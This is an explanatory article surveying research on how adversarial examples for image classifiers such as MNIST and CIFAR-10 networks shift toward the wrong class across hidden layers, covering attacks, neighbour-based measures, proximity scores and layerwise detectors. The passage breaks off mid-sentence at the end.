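# How adversarial examples move through a network's layers toward the wrong class, and what sets their speed

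## Adversarial examples, hidden layers and what speed means here

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In the standard case, a photograph looks the same to a person after the change, but the network switches from the right label to a wrong one. Christian Szegedy and co-workers published the first such images for deep networks in 2014, and many attacks and defences followed. Bečková (2024) reviewed that literature in *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks*, found no defence that gives complete robustness, and described a shift in research toward what these inputs do inside a network.

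A network computes its output layer by layer. An adversarial example is almost identical to an image that the network classifies correctly, but the network gives it a different label, so the numbers computed for the two inputs must diverge at some point in the network. Researchers have measured where this happens, and the location varies with the attack, the pair of classes and the network.

### The classifier as a chain of layers

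An image classifier takes the pixel values as a vector $x$ and applies a series of functions, called layers, to it. Pócoš (2024), in *Robustness, attention and explainability of neural networks*, writes $f_i$ for the $i$-th layer, so $x$ becomes $f_1(x)$, then $f_2(f_1(x))$, and so on. A layer's activation is the vector it outputs for a given input, and the hidden layers are those between the input and the output.

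In a fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, usually followed by a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights, called filters, across the image, so each output depends only on a small patch. Pooling layers then shrink the result by keeping the largest or average value in each patch. The number of values per layer, called its width, therefore changes considerably along a convolutional network.

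The last step is simpler than the rest. If $h$ is the activation of the last hidden layer, the network computes one score per class, $Z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $y_i$. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the choice between classes $a$ and $b$ depends only on the sign of $(w_a - w_b)\cdot h + (b_a - b_b)$. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat in the last hidden layer, and any bending happens in the layers up to and including that one.

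Most of the direct measurements come from small networks and small images. MNIST has 28×28 greyscale images of single, centred handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows items of clothing. SVHN has 32×32 colour crops of house numbers from Google Street View, sometimes with parts of neighbouring digits in the frame, and CIFAR-10 has 32×32 colour images of animals and vehicles. All four datasets have ten classes.

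### Measuring and making a perturbation

The altered image is $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The original class is the correct class of $x$, and the predicted class is the wrong one that the network gives to $x + \delta$. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack can end in any wrong class. Random changes of the same size rarely cause a misclassification, which is part of why the discovery of adversarial examples surprised people. Noise images that a network confidently assigns to some class, known as fooling images or rubbish-class examples, fall outside the definition because they resemble no real input.

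"Slightly" needs a measure, and the usual ones are the Lp norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p = 2$ it is ordinary Euclidean length. By convention, L0 counts the changed pixels and L-infinity is the largest single change. The choice of $p$ can affect which of two changes counts as larger. In an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L-infinity of 0.1. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 in all three, so it is the smaller change under L2 but ten times as large under L-infinity.

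The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the cheapest of the common attacks. It computes how the network's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, responds to each pixel, and then moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, l))$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $l$ is the correct label. The method's inventors explain why such a crude step works by considering a single weighted sum. If the sum has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the perturbation's L-infinity size stays at $\epsilon$.

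Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind from a random starting point near the original image. Whenever the total change to any pixel exceeds $\epsilon$, the attack clips it back to that limit. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) followed several kinds of adversarial example through the same networks. Because PGD typically produces changes close to the limit, they ran it with limits ranging from 0.01 to 0.15 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

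The Carlini and Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest L2 change that produces the error. In its targeted form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $t$ is the target class, the logits are those of the altered image, and a search over values of $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term falls as the target's logit overtakes its strongest rival, and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$. With $\kappa$ at zero there is nothing to gain from going further, and the finished image lies just across the boundary. The elastic-net attack (EAD) adds a penalty on the L1 norm to the same objective. That penalty favours leaving most pixels alone, so the surviving changes are fewer and look sharper.

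For L0, Pócoš and colleagues built their own attack. It computes the gradient of the loss, selects the pixel with the largest absolute gradient, tries a grid of values for that pixel, and keeps the value that most reduces the probability of the correct class. Then it moves to another pixel. It stops when the network misclassifies the image or after 50 pixels.

PGD uses a fixed perturbation budget to raise the loss, while the other attacks in the comparison try to keep the perturbation small, each in its own norm. It is therefore unsurprising that the examples they produce behave differently inside a network, with PGD examples approaching the predicted class in earlier layers.

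### Speed, counted in layers

Convergence speed here means how early in the network's layers an adversarial example's activation comes to resemble activations of the predicted class. It is unrelated to how quickly the attack algorithm runs. FGSM needs one gradient computation and the original method of Szegedy and co-workers needed a computationally intensive optimisation, but both attacks finish before the measurement begins. The image then passes through the layers once, like any other image. An attack that takes thousands of steps can produce an example that resembles the wrong class by the second layer, or one that never resembles it.

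A convenient marker is the crossing layer, the first layer at which a stated measure places the example nearer the predicted class than the original class. Researchers count layers differently, however. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Bečková describes, a block of two convolutions and a pooling step counts as four layers, because the software treats dropout (the random zeroing of units during training) as a separate layer. "Layer 10" in one study may therefore be at the same depth as "layer 7" in another, so comparisons are safest within one network.

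Pócoš and colleagues describe three ways the wrong answer could arise. The activation might drift away from the original class a little in each layer. It might jump to the wrong class at a particular layer. Or it might stay with the original class through all the hidden layers, with the error arising only at the final readout.

Each possibility would affect the neighbour ratio differently. To calculate this ratio at a given layer, one finds the training images whose activations are closest to the adversarial example's, keeps only those from the original and predicted classes, and takes the share that belong to the original class. The ratio would decline steadily across layers if the drift were gradual, and fall sharply between two adjacent layers if there were a jump. In the readout case, it would stay above one half through the last hidden layer, so there would be no crossing layer.

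That last case is possible even though the readout is only a weighted sum, because an activation can have mostly original-class neighbours and still lie just across the flat boundary between classes. This can happen particularly when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. A collection of examples can include more than one of the three cases, and different attacks on the same network could follow different routes.

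### Why raw distances do not settle it

The distances from an adversarial activation to each class are informative within a single layer. Pócoš and colleagues first measured them layer by layer, averaging the distances to the correct class, the predicted class and the other classes, and concluded that these averages cannot trace the movement from one class to another through the network.

Euclidean distances are hard to compare between layers of different widths. Euclidean distance adds up squared differences over all coordinates, so it grows with the number of coordinates even when the difference per coordinate stays the same. If two activations differ by 0.1 in every coordinate, they are 10 apart in a layer of 10,000 values and 1 apart in a layer of 100. A plot would show the distance falling by 90% between the two layers, and a reader might mistake this for convergence.

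Equal widths remove only part of the problem. If all the weights and biases of one hidden layer in a ReLU network are multiplied by ten and the next layer's weights are divided by ten, the output stays the same, but distances between activations in that hidden layer grow tenfold. Raw distance therefore reflects an arbitrary choice of scale as well as the position of the example.

Two methods avoid this problem. Counting neighbours, as above, uses only the order of distances within a layer, so the layer's width and scale don't directly affect the count. The other method, which Bečková calls a proximity score, translates each activation back into a blend of training images and measures the blend's distance from each class in the input space, which always has the same number of dimensions.

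### What unaltered images do

Both measures are hard to interpret without their values for ordinary images. If two classes are well mixed in an early layer, an unaltered picture of a 4 may have many 9s among its neighbours there, so finding 9s around an adversarial 4 would not be a sign of the attack.

The expected pattern is called the manifold disentanglement hypothesis. A manifold here is a low-dimensional, possibly curved region of a high-dimensional space. For example, images of cats occupy a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. According to the hypothesis, the manifolds of different classes start out tangled together, and successive layers flatten and separate them until a linear readout can tell them apart. Brahma, Wu and She (2016), in *Why Deep Learning Works*, proposed several measures of entanglement and reported support for the flattening idea on synthetic and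 real data.

Because the readout is linear, a network that classifies 98% of images correctly must have classes that are almost linearly separable in its last hidden layer. Experiments can show how the representations reach that state through the earlier layers.

Kuzma and Farkaš (2019), in *Embedding complexity of learned representations in neural networks*, examined that route in fully connected networks with one to seven hidden layers of 100 units each. They combined each depth with each of four activation functions and trained the resulting 28 designs on MNIST and SVHN. At each layer they used t-SNE, which arranges points in the plane so that close neighbours stay close, and recorded how badly the arrangement fitted the original activations. A poor fit means high "embedding complexity". On MNIST the complexity fell at every layer. On SVHN it rose over the first two or three layers and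 then fell steadily. The choice of activation function made little difference.

The constant width of 100 units avoids the dimension problem. But t-SNE starts from random positions and its result depends on its settings, so Bečková and her co-workers followed up in 2021 with two deterministic checks. They counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance within each class. This count fell consistently through the layers on MNIST. On SVHN it again rose before it fell, and on Fashion-MNIST the pattern depended on the class. On Fashion-MNIST only, they also compared the spread within classes with the distance between class averages. The classes moved apart toward the final layers, but the spread within them showed no clear trend.

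The t-SNE fit ignores class labels, and the variance count is taken within one class at a time, so the contrast between MNIST and SVHN is strictly in how complicated the activations are. It is reasonable to infer that the classes also separate more steadily on MNIST, but the evidence for this is less direct. It is unclear why SVHN's activations get more complicated first, though the dataset's varied colours, backgrounds and stray digits may contribute.

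Ansuini et al. (2019), in *Intrinsic Dimension of Data Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same rise and fall in other networks when they estimated how many dimensions the data occupy at each layer, allowing for curvature. The pattern was absent in untrained networks and in networks trained on random labels. Linear estimates, like the variance count, did not show it in that study, although the Bratislava group's linear count did on SVHN. Ansuini et al. also concluded that the final representations have few dimensions but are not necessarily flat, which fits poorly with the flattening half of the hypothesis.

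An adversarial example's crossing layer therefore has to be compared with clean data at the same depth. In an SVHN network whose activations are still growing more complicated at the second layer, a neighbour ratio near one half at that layer could mean only that the two classes have not yet separated. In the last hidden layer, where unaltered images of the two classes are well separated, the same ratio would mean that the adversarial example had actually moved toward the wrong class.

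## Where adversarial examples sit among real images at each layer

The simplest way to locate an adversarial activation is to look at the labels of its nearest training images, as the neighbour ratio does. If an altered stop sign's nearest neighbours are stop signs in the early layers and speed limit signs in the late ones, its activation moved from one class to the other somewhere in between.

### Neighbours at every layer

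Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built a classifier on this idea. Their method, DkNN for short, leaves the trained network untouched and changes only the way one reads a prediction from it. For a test image $x$, DkNN finds the 75 nearest training images at each layer and collects their labels. Nearness here is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two activation vectors and not on their lengths, so the arbitrary scale of a layer drops out. For each candidate class $j$, DkNN then counts the neighbours that carry some other label:

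$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\big|\{\,i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\,\}\big|$$

Here $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda$ holds the 75 labels from layer $\lambda$. Papernot and McDaniel call $\alpha$ the nonconformity. In a four-layer network, if 290 of an image's 300 neighbours are labelled "3", the image has a nonconformity of 10 for the class "3".

A raw count is hard to judge, so they compare it with counts for ordinary images. They set aside 750 test images (850 for one dataset) as a calibration set and compute each one's nonconformity for its correct label. $p_j(x)$ is the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least $\alpha(x,j)$. DkNN predicts the class with the largest $p_j$, and that value is the prediction's credibility. A credibility of 0.05 means that only 5% of calibration images had as little support from the training data, or less.

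On unaltered images, DkNN was about as accurate as the network alone (99.1% compared with 99.2% on MNIST). Their accuracy differed much more on attacked images. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, first by the network alone and then by DkNN. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign images in 43 classes. The basic iterative method repeats small FGSM steps, much as PGD does.

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
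|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1 → 54.9 | 9.3 → 28.6 | 12.3 → 22.3 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.7 → 16.8 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 6.5 → 13.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.7 → 94.4 | 4.7 → 80.5 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

These accuracies give some information about the path. Since $p_j$ can only fall as $\alpha$ rises, DkNN predicts, ties aside, the class with the most neighbours summed over all layers. For 94.4% of the Carlini and Wagner images on MNIST, this was still the original class. Papernot and McDaniel ran this attack with $\kappa=0$, so the images stopped just across the boundary. These images evidently kept neighbours from their original class through much of the network, while the iterative examples had mostly lost theirs. Papernot and McDaniel suspect that the iterative examples contain some real characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why they often fool other networks.

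A sum over layers doesn't show where the change happens, so the two researchers also examined each layer separately on the traffic signs, counting how many different labels appeared among the 75 neighbours. The number fell toward the output for both clean and adversarial images, but in the lower layers it was higher for the adversarial ones. They conclude that the neighbours change gradually from the correct class to the wrong one, as successive nonlinear layers magnify the perturbation. The label counts are better evidence of a gradual move away from the correct class than of a gradual move toward the wrong one. A wider mix of neighbours in an early layer shows that the example has become ambiguous there, but the extra labels need not include the class that the network finally predicts.

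Papernot and McDaniel also argue on logical grounds that, because the input starts in the correct class, some layer must have moved it to the wrong one. That is true, but the layer could be the final readout, so the error could appear only there.

### How fast the correct neighbours disappear

Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, measured the change with a simpler test. They gave each activation the label of its nearest training image and checked whether that label was correct. They used VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and compared against 200 training images per class. These figures, given as percentages, are probably for MNIST, since the network's accuracy under FGSM matches the one they report for MNIST elsewhere.

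| Images | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.53 | 98.91 | 98.20 | 96.75 | – |
| FGSM | 69.19 | 44.51 | 26.35 | 23.29 | 19.94 |
| PGD | – | 18.45 | 7.61 | 4.82 | 3.89 |

The row for unaltered images shows that the classes are already well separated at layer 4, so overlap between them cannot explain the low adversarial figures. By layer 7, about 55% of the FGSM images and 82% of the PGD images had a nearest neighbour from a wrong class. Between layer 13 and the output, accuracy fell by only another three points for FGSM and one for PGD, so few of the errors could have arisen at the very end.

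Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, twice the largest limit Pócoš and colleagues used for PGD on MNIST. A smaller perturbation might well take effect in a later layer. The test also counts any wrong label, so an 8 that is changing into a 3 fails the test if its nearest neighbour is a 5. The neighbour ratio avoids this by keeping only the original and predicted classes.

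The smooth decline is also an average over many images. If a quarter of the images jumped to the wrong class at layer 4, another quarter at layer 7, and so on, the average would fall steadily even though no single image moved gradually. Asadi and colleagues describe a gradual shift, but their table is equally consistent with sudden jumps at different layers.

As an attempted defence, they replaced the correlations between the channels of the adversarial activation at a chosen layer with those of the clean training image nearest to the input in pixel space. Doing this at layer 7 on PGD images raised the nearest-neighbour accuracy there from 18% to 59%, but the accuracy fell back to 21% three layers later and was 19% at layer 13. The repaired activations evidently still contained enough of the perturbation for the later layers to move them away from the correct class again. The same operation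 at layer 13 brought the whole network's accuracy to 91%. Some of that gain may come from the clean image's own statistics, since that image often belongs to the correct class.

Asadi and colleagues also plotted their activations in two dimensions using t-SNE. The attacked images sit among their own class in pixel space and among other classes in the deep layers. Such plots can mislead because at most three points in a plane can all be equally far from each other, while ten class centres can be in a layer of 512 values. An adversarial activation that is equally far from all ten classes will look closer to some than to others wherever it is plotted. t-SNE also isn't guaranteed to preserve longer distances, so the nearest-neighbour percentages are better evidence.

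### Leaving one class and reaching another

An activation can leave its original class without reaching the predicted one, so it helps to measure the two separately. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, measured both at the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. For each of 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they made ten adversarial examples targeting the ten classes to which the networks gave the lowest probabilities. They optimised each example against all three networks at once.

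Write $a$ for the adversarial activation, $Y$ for the activations of real images of the original class, $T$ for those of the target class, and $D$ for the average Euclidean distance between two groups. The two ratios are

$$r_1=\frac{D(a,Y)}{D(Y,Y)},\qquad r_2=\frac{D(a,T)}{D(Y,T)}$$

An $r_1$ above 1 means the example is farther from the original class than that class's images typically are from each other. An $r_2$ below 1 means the example is closer to the target class than images of the original class normally are. Dividing by another distance from the same layer corrects for differences in width and scale between layers.

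| Network | Average $r_1$ | Average $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 |

The examples had therefore moved away from the original class and part of the way toward the target. It is less clear whether they had ended up nearer to the target than to the original class, because the two ratios have different denominators. An example $a$ is nearer to $T$ than to $Y$ when $D(Y,T)/D(Y,Y)$ is smaller than $r_1/r_2$. Using the averages, this threshold is 1.34 for AlexNet, 1.73 for VGG-16 and 1.76 for ResNet-18. So in AlexNet the typical example was nearer to the target only if images of two different classes are less than about a third farther apart than images of one class.

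Dong and colleagues studied single neurons, which gives some indirect evidence about depth. One neuron in VGG-16's last pooling layer responded to bird heads in ordinary photographs. Among adversarial images, it responded to objects of many kinds that the network labelled as birds, and it did not respond to real birds that the network labelled as something else. They then scored neurons from all the convolutional layers by how closely related in meaning the images that activated each neuron most were. The responses of neurons tuned to a narrow, high-level concept matched the target class. The responses of neurons tuned to a broad feature, such as a colour or a texture, matched the picture's true content more closely. High-level neurons tend to be in deeper layers, so this is consistent with an adversarial example's early activations still representing the original object while its late ones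 represent the target.

### Tracing the path through the network

Neighbour counts treat a layer as one long vector. Other studies identify the parts of the network that matter for a given prediction and compare those parts between images.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call these parts a datapath. A convolutional layer outputs one grid of values per filter, known as a feature map, and the datapath is a small set of feature maps that is enough to reproduce the network's prediction. They look for the subset $F_s$ of all feature maps $F$ that minimises

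$$\big(p(x)-p(x;F_s)\big)^2+\lambda|F_s|$$

where $p(x)$ is the full network's prediction, $p(x;F_s)$ is the prediction from the subset alone, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise size. Several feature maps can detect the same thing (in a small test network, two of them both detected deer heads), so equally good datapaths for similar images may have little in common. To reduce this randomness, Cao and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the datapaths of the images they compare.

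The researchers followed images through the 101 layers of ResNet-101 in sets of three: a normal image of the source class, its adversarial version, and a normal image of the class the network wrongly predicted. In their main case, the network mistook an altered panda image for a guenon monkey. The adversarial image's datapath first ran alongside the normal panda's, began to diverge from it at one layer, moved steadily closer to the monkey's, and finally merged with it.

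An expert who had helped win an adversarial attack competition then traced the causes backward. A feature map for black-and-white edges had not responded to the outline of the panda's ear, so a deeper map that normally responds to round black patches did not respond to the ear either. In the same corner of the image, a map for animal eyes responded to the added noise, and later maps combined this "eye" with some existing markings into a monkey's face. The network thus lost evidence for the panda and gained evidence for the monkey through two partly separate chains. A cannon was misclassified as a racket in the same way. The network failed to detect the cannon's wheel, while streaks on the ground activated a map for racket nets.

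The expert chose both images by hand, so they may not be typical. Cao and colleagues also ran an automatic test on 1,000 images from 100 classes. At each layer, they subtracted the adversarial datapath's distance to the target from its distance to the source. They counted a diverging and merging pattern only if this difference rose at each of the last eight layers and ended at its maximum. When they compared each adversarial example with its most similar target image, the average score was 0.042, or about one example in 24. An earlier method of extracting datapaths scored 0.011. The panda's smooth curve is therefore rare by this measure, but a single small dip is enough to fail the test, so the other examples may still have approached the target.

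Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, found a similar difference between a single example and the group. They computed how strongly each pixel spreads to every feature map of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. For each feature map, they then recorded the share of the image's area whose strongest pathways lead there, which gave 5,696 numbers per image across 18 layers. In one image of a deer that FGSM had caused the network to classify as an airplane, the main pathways gradually approached those of a real airplane and moved away from those of the original deer.

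Across 400 such groups, however, the adversarial images were farther from real images of the predicted class than the unaltered originals were. This doesn't contradict the deer example, because a single distance over all 18 layers can hide movement toward the predicted class in the last few. But it does show that a network can process images very differently and still give them the same label. FGSM may push many images into a region that resembles neither class.

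Carrara, Falchi and colleagues measured how far each input's activation lay from a set of reference points at every layer, which gave a sequence of distances from the first layer to the last. They derived the reference points from the training images, and *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes them as the medians of each class. Adversarial inputs usually strayed from these points and produced sequences unlike those of authentic images. They used a recurrent neural network to detect adversarial inputs from the sequences.

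### What detectors reveal about depth

Carrara's system is a detector, which flags adversarial inputs without correcting them. A detector that works on one layer's activations can succeed only if adversarial and ordinary activations differ there, so its success is useful evidence about the path adversarial examples take. Detectors measure something slightly different from neighbour counts, though, because an activation can look abnormal without resembling the predicted class, or resemble that class so well that it looks normal.

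*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest comparison of layers. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. One trained only on clean activations reconstructs unusual ones badly, so its error roughly measures their distance from the manifold of normal data. Wójcik and colleagues trained one autoencoder at the end of each main block of a ResNet-34 and a 100-layer DenseNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They used each autoencoder's reconstruction error and the length of its code to measure how much each layer contributed to telling adversarial from normal images.

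An early block contributed most for FGSM, while the last two blocks mattered more for the other attacks, which included PGD, Carlini and Wagner, and DeepFool (an attack that steps toward the nearest decision boundary). Wójcik and colleagues interpret this to mean that FGSM examples leave the manifold quickly, while examples from the more sophisticated attacks stay inside it for several layers.

The detection scores combine all the layers, so they measure how detectable each attack is overall. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 50% is chance. The ranges cover both networks and all three datasets.

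| Attack | Detector trained on adversarial examples | Detector trained on clean data only |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.8–100% | 78–99% |
| PGD | 97–99.6% | 71–94% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 95–98% | 62–90% |
| DeepFool | 78–97% | 62–89% |

PGD examples become visible late in the autoencoder study, but they have wrong-class neighbours by layer 7 of 13 in the nearest-neighbour figures above. Both results can hold because the autoencoders were trained on all classes together, so an activation that moves from one class's region to another's still counts as normal. A PGD example could therefore pick up features of the wrong class early and still give a low reconstruction error. This is an inference, since the two studies use different networks and datasets, but it agrees with Papernot and McDaniel's suspicion about iterative attacks.

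Another detector uses *local intrinsic dimensionality*, a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid block, so the growth rate reveals the local number of dimensions. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) proposed computing this measure for the activations at each hidden layer and using the values to recognise adversarial examples, including those from FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack.

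Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested the measure on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under conditions the original analysis had left out. It was ineffective for adversarial examples built on a different network and then transferred. It was also limited when they varied the confidence level of the attack, such as the margin $\kappa$ in the Carlini and Wagner attack. Because the measure's success depends on these settings, it describes one family of adversarial examples rather than all of them.

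Mizrahi and colleagues' 2025 detector attaches small networks to the intermediate layers of a classifier. They trained each one only on clean images to pull activations of the same class together and push different classes apart, so that a small shift toward another class is easier to detect. They tested the detector on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

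For each combination of network and dataset, they kept only the layers from a certain depth onward. The starting point ranged from position 3 to 7 of 16 in ResNet-50, 5 to 8 of 13 in VGG-16, and 3 to 6 of 12 in the transformer. They chose these layers by how well the classes separate on clean validation images, without using any attack, so the starting point shows where the class becomes readable and only indirectly where adversarial examples deviate.

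The detector's average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of adversarial images caught, was 90.1%, compared with 82.1% for the plain version of DkNN. Both figures come from attacks that targeted only the classifier. Mizrahi and colleagues then used an attack that also pushes the hidden activations toward those of clean images from the nearest wrong class. The new detector's score fell to 70.0% and DkNN's to 71.2%. Those scores are only slightly above the 66.7% that a detector would get by flagging every image in a test set that is half adversarial.

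Papernot and McDaniel tried a similar attack on DkNN in 2018, forcing the first layer's activation to match that of an image from another class. The attack succeeded for 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images, but people found the successful images ambiguous or saw the wrong digit. Moving an example at the first layer can apparently require visible changes to the image.

An ordinary attack only has to change the network's output and doesn't constrain the hidden activations. If the attacker adds those activations to the objective, the examples can take a different path through the same network to the same wrong label. The measured path therefore depends on both the attack and the network, and a fair comparison of attacks must test them all on the same network.

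## Four attacks compared on the same networks

In 2022, Pócoš and colleagues ran four attacks against each of three small networks and applied the same measures to the hidden layers. The attacks were their own pixel-by-pixel attack for L0, the elastic-net attack (EAD) for L1, the Carlini and Wagner attack for L2 and PGD for L-infinity. Two of the researchers, Bečková and Pócoš, described the experiment again in their 2024 theses, with some details missing from the original paper.

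### The networks and the noise control

Two of the networks classify MNIST digits. One is fully connected, with two hidden layers of 128 units, and is 98.0% accurate. The other has two convolutional layers with 16 filters each, and max-pooling, and is 98.9% accurate. The third network classifies CIFAR-10 images with 87.2% accuracy. It has three blocks of convolution and pooling, then a fully connected layer of 256 units. The researchers avoided state-of-the-art networks because more sophisticated designs could affect the hidden layers in unpredictable ways.

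All four attacks were untargeted. Pócoš gives a total of about 12,000 altered inputs per network, which covers the four attacks and two sets of rubbish-class images together. (The wording of the 2022 paper could also mean 12,000 per attack.)

Any change to an image shifts its activations a little. To control for this, the researchers compared each original image with its adversarial version and with a copy containing random Gaussian noise of the same magnitude as the adversarial perturbation. They averaged the distances from each kind of image to the correct class, the wrongly predicted class and the remaining classes. In the early layers, the adversarial images had nearly the same distances as the originals. In the later layers, they moved toward the wrongly predicted class, while the noisy images' distances stayed almost identical to those of the originals. The movement therefore depends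 on the direction of the perturbation, not only its size.

Unaltered images were also closer, on average, to the class the attack would later produce than to the other wrong classes. Pócoš and colleagues suggest that an untargeted attack usually shifts the output toward the closest wrong class.

These averages cannot be compared across layers because the layers have different widths. Even within one layer, an original image was only marginally closer to its own class than to the wrong one, which is common in high-dimensional spaces, where most distances are similar. The researchers therefore designed two other measures.

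### Counting neighbours from two classes

The neighbour ratio adapts Papernot and McDaniel's DkNN. If $N_i$ is the set of the example's $k$ nearest training images at layer $i$, drawn only from the original class $o$ and the predicted class $p$, the ratio is

$$r_i=\frac{|\{z\in N_i : z \text{ belongs to class } o\}|}{k}$$

If $k$ is 50 and 40 of the neighbours belong to the original class, the ratio is 0.8.

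Because the ratio ignores the other eight classes, it can't show when an example is near neither of the two it compares. For example, if an altered 4 ends up surrounded by 7s but the network calls it a 9, the ratio compares only the more distant 4s and 9s, and could be high or low.

The researchers averaged the ratio over all examples with the same $o$ and $p$, and plotted the averages for three pairs per network. Ten classes give 90 possible pairs. If the 12,000 inputs were spread evenly over the six kinds and the 90 pairs, each group would have only about 22 examples, so the researchers chose pairs with about 100 or more examples for every attack.

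PGD examples switched most completely from neighbours in the correct class to neighbours in the predicted class. In the fully connected network and the CIFAR-10 network, almost all of their neighbours came from the predicted class after several layers. In the convolutional MNIST network, this switch appeared only at the end. L0 examples ended with slightly more neighbours from the predicted class than from the correct one. L1 and L2 examples behaved similarly to each other and often had more neighbours from the correct class even near the last hidden layer. Pócoš's thesis groups the L0 examples with the L1 and L2 ones as usually staying near the correct class, so the L0 majority must have been small.

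Apart from the PGD examples, adversarial activations moved slowly toward the wrong class in the fully connected network and stayed much closer to the correct class in the convolutional MNIST network. In the CIFAR-10 network, the ratio mostly fluctuated around one half, which could just mean that the two classes still overlapped there.

For PGD in the fully connected network, the ratio dropped suddenly about halfway through, somewhere around the start of the second hidden layer. Pócoš counts each linear step and each activation function separately, so the two hidden layers give only four measurement points.

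The ratio can also drop suddenly when the activation moves steadily. Suppose two classes form tight clusters 10 units apart, and an activation moves from one to the other by 2 units per layer. After two layers it is 4 units from the original class and 6 from the predicted class, so all its nearest neighbours still belong to the original class. One layer later the distances are 6 and 4, so all its nearest neighbours belong to the predicted class and the ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.

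### Rebuilding an activation from training images

The proximity score uses distances and can therefore register gradual movement that a neighbour count misses. Bečková gives the procedure for one adversarial activation $a$ at one layer:

1. Find the $k$ training images, from any class, whose activations $a_1,\dots,a_k$ at this layer are nearest to $a$.
2. Find the blend of these activations that comes closest to $a$. The weights $\gamma_j$ cannot be negative and must add up to one:

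$$\min_{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_k}\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_j a_j-a\Big\|_2$$

3. Apply the same weights to the $k$ training images themselves, pixel by pixel. The result is a blended image $\tilde{x}$.
4. Find the $k$ images of the original class that are nearest to $\tilde{x}$ in pixel space, and measure the distance from $\tilde{x}$ to the closest blend of them. Do the same for the predicted class.

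The convex hull of some points is the set of all their possible blends. For three points, it is a filled triangle. Here, the hull of a few neighbours approximates the manifold near the point of interest, though the manifold may curve on a larger scale.

The two distances from step 4 are the proximity scores, and a lower score means the example is closer to that class. For an altered 4 that the network classifies as a 9, the blend in an early layer might give 90% of the weight to 4s and look like a 4. If the activation moved toward the 9s, blends from later layers would look more and more like a 9.

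Bečková reports two class pairs for each network, and the results agree with the neighbour counts. Adversarial examples generally moved farther from the original class and closer to the predicted class through the layers. PGD had the largest effect. The shift was gradual in the fully connected network and happened mostly in the last few layers of both convolutional networks. The networks also misclassified some examples that were still closer to the original class at the last hidden layer.

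The two methods agree, which is reassuring, but both can miss the same kind of change. Step 2 replaces the activation $a$ with the nearest blend of real activations, which discards any part of $a$ that lies outside their hull. If an attack pushes an activation in a direction in which real images hardly vary, the nearest blend may be the same as for the unaltered image, and the proximity scores would then not change. Neighbour counts can also miss such a push, because it increases the activation's distance to every training image by about the same amount.

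### Among the test images or apart from them

Adversarial examples could lie among real images or form a separate group nearby, and neither measure distinguishes the two cases. To find out, the researchers calculated the soft nearest neighbour loss, a measure of entanglement. For $n$ points $x_i$ with group labels $y_i$, it is

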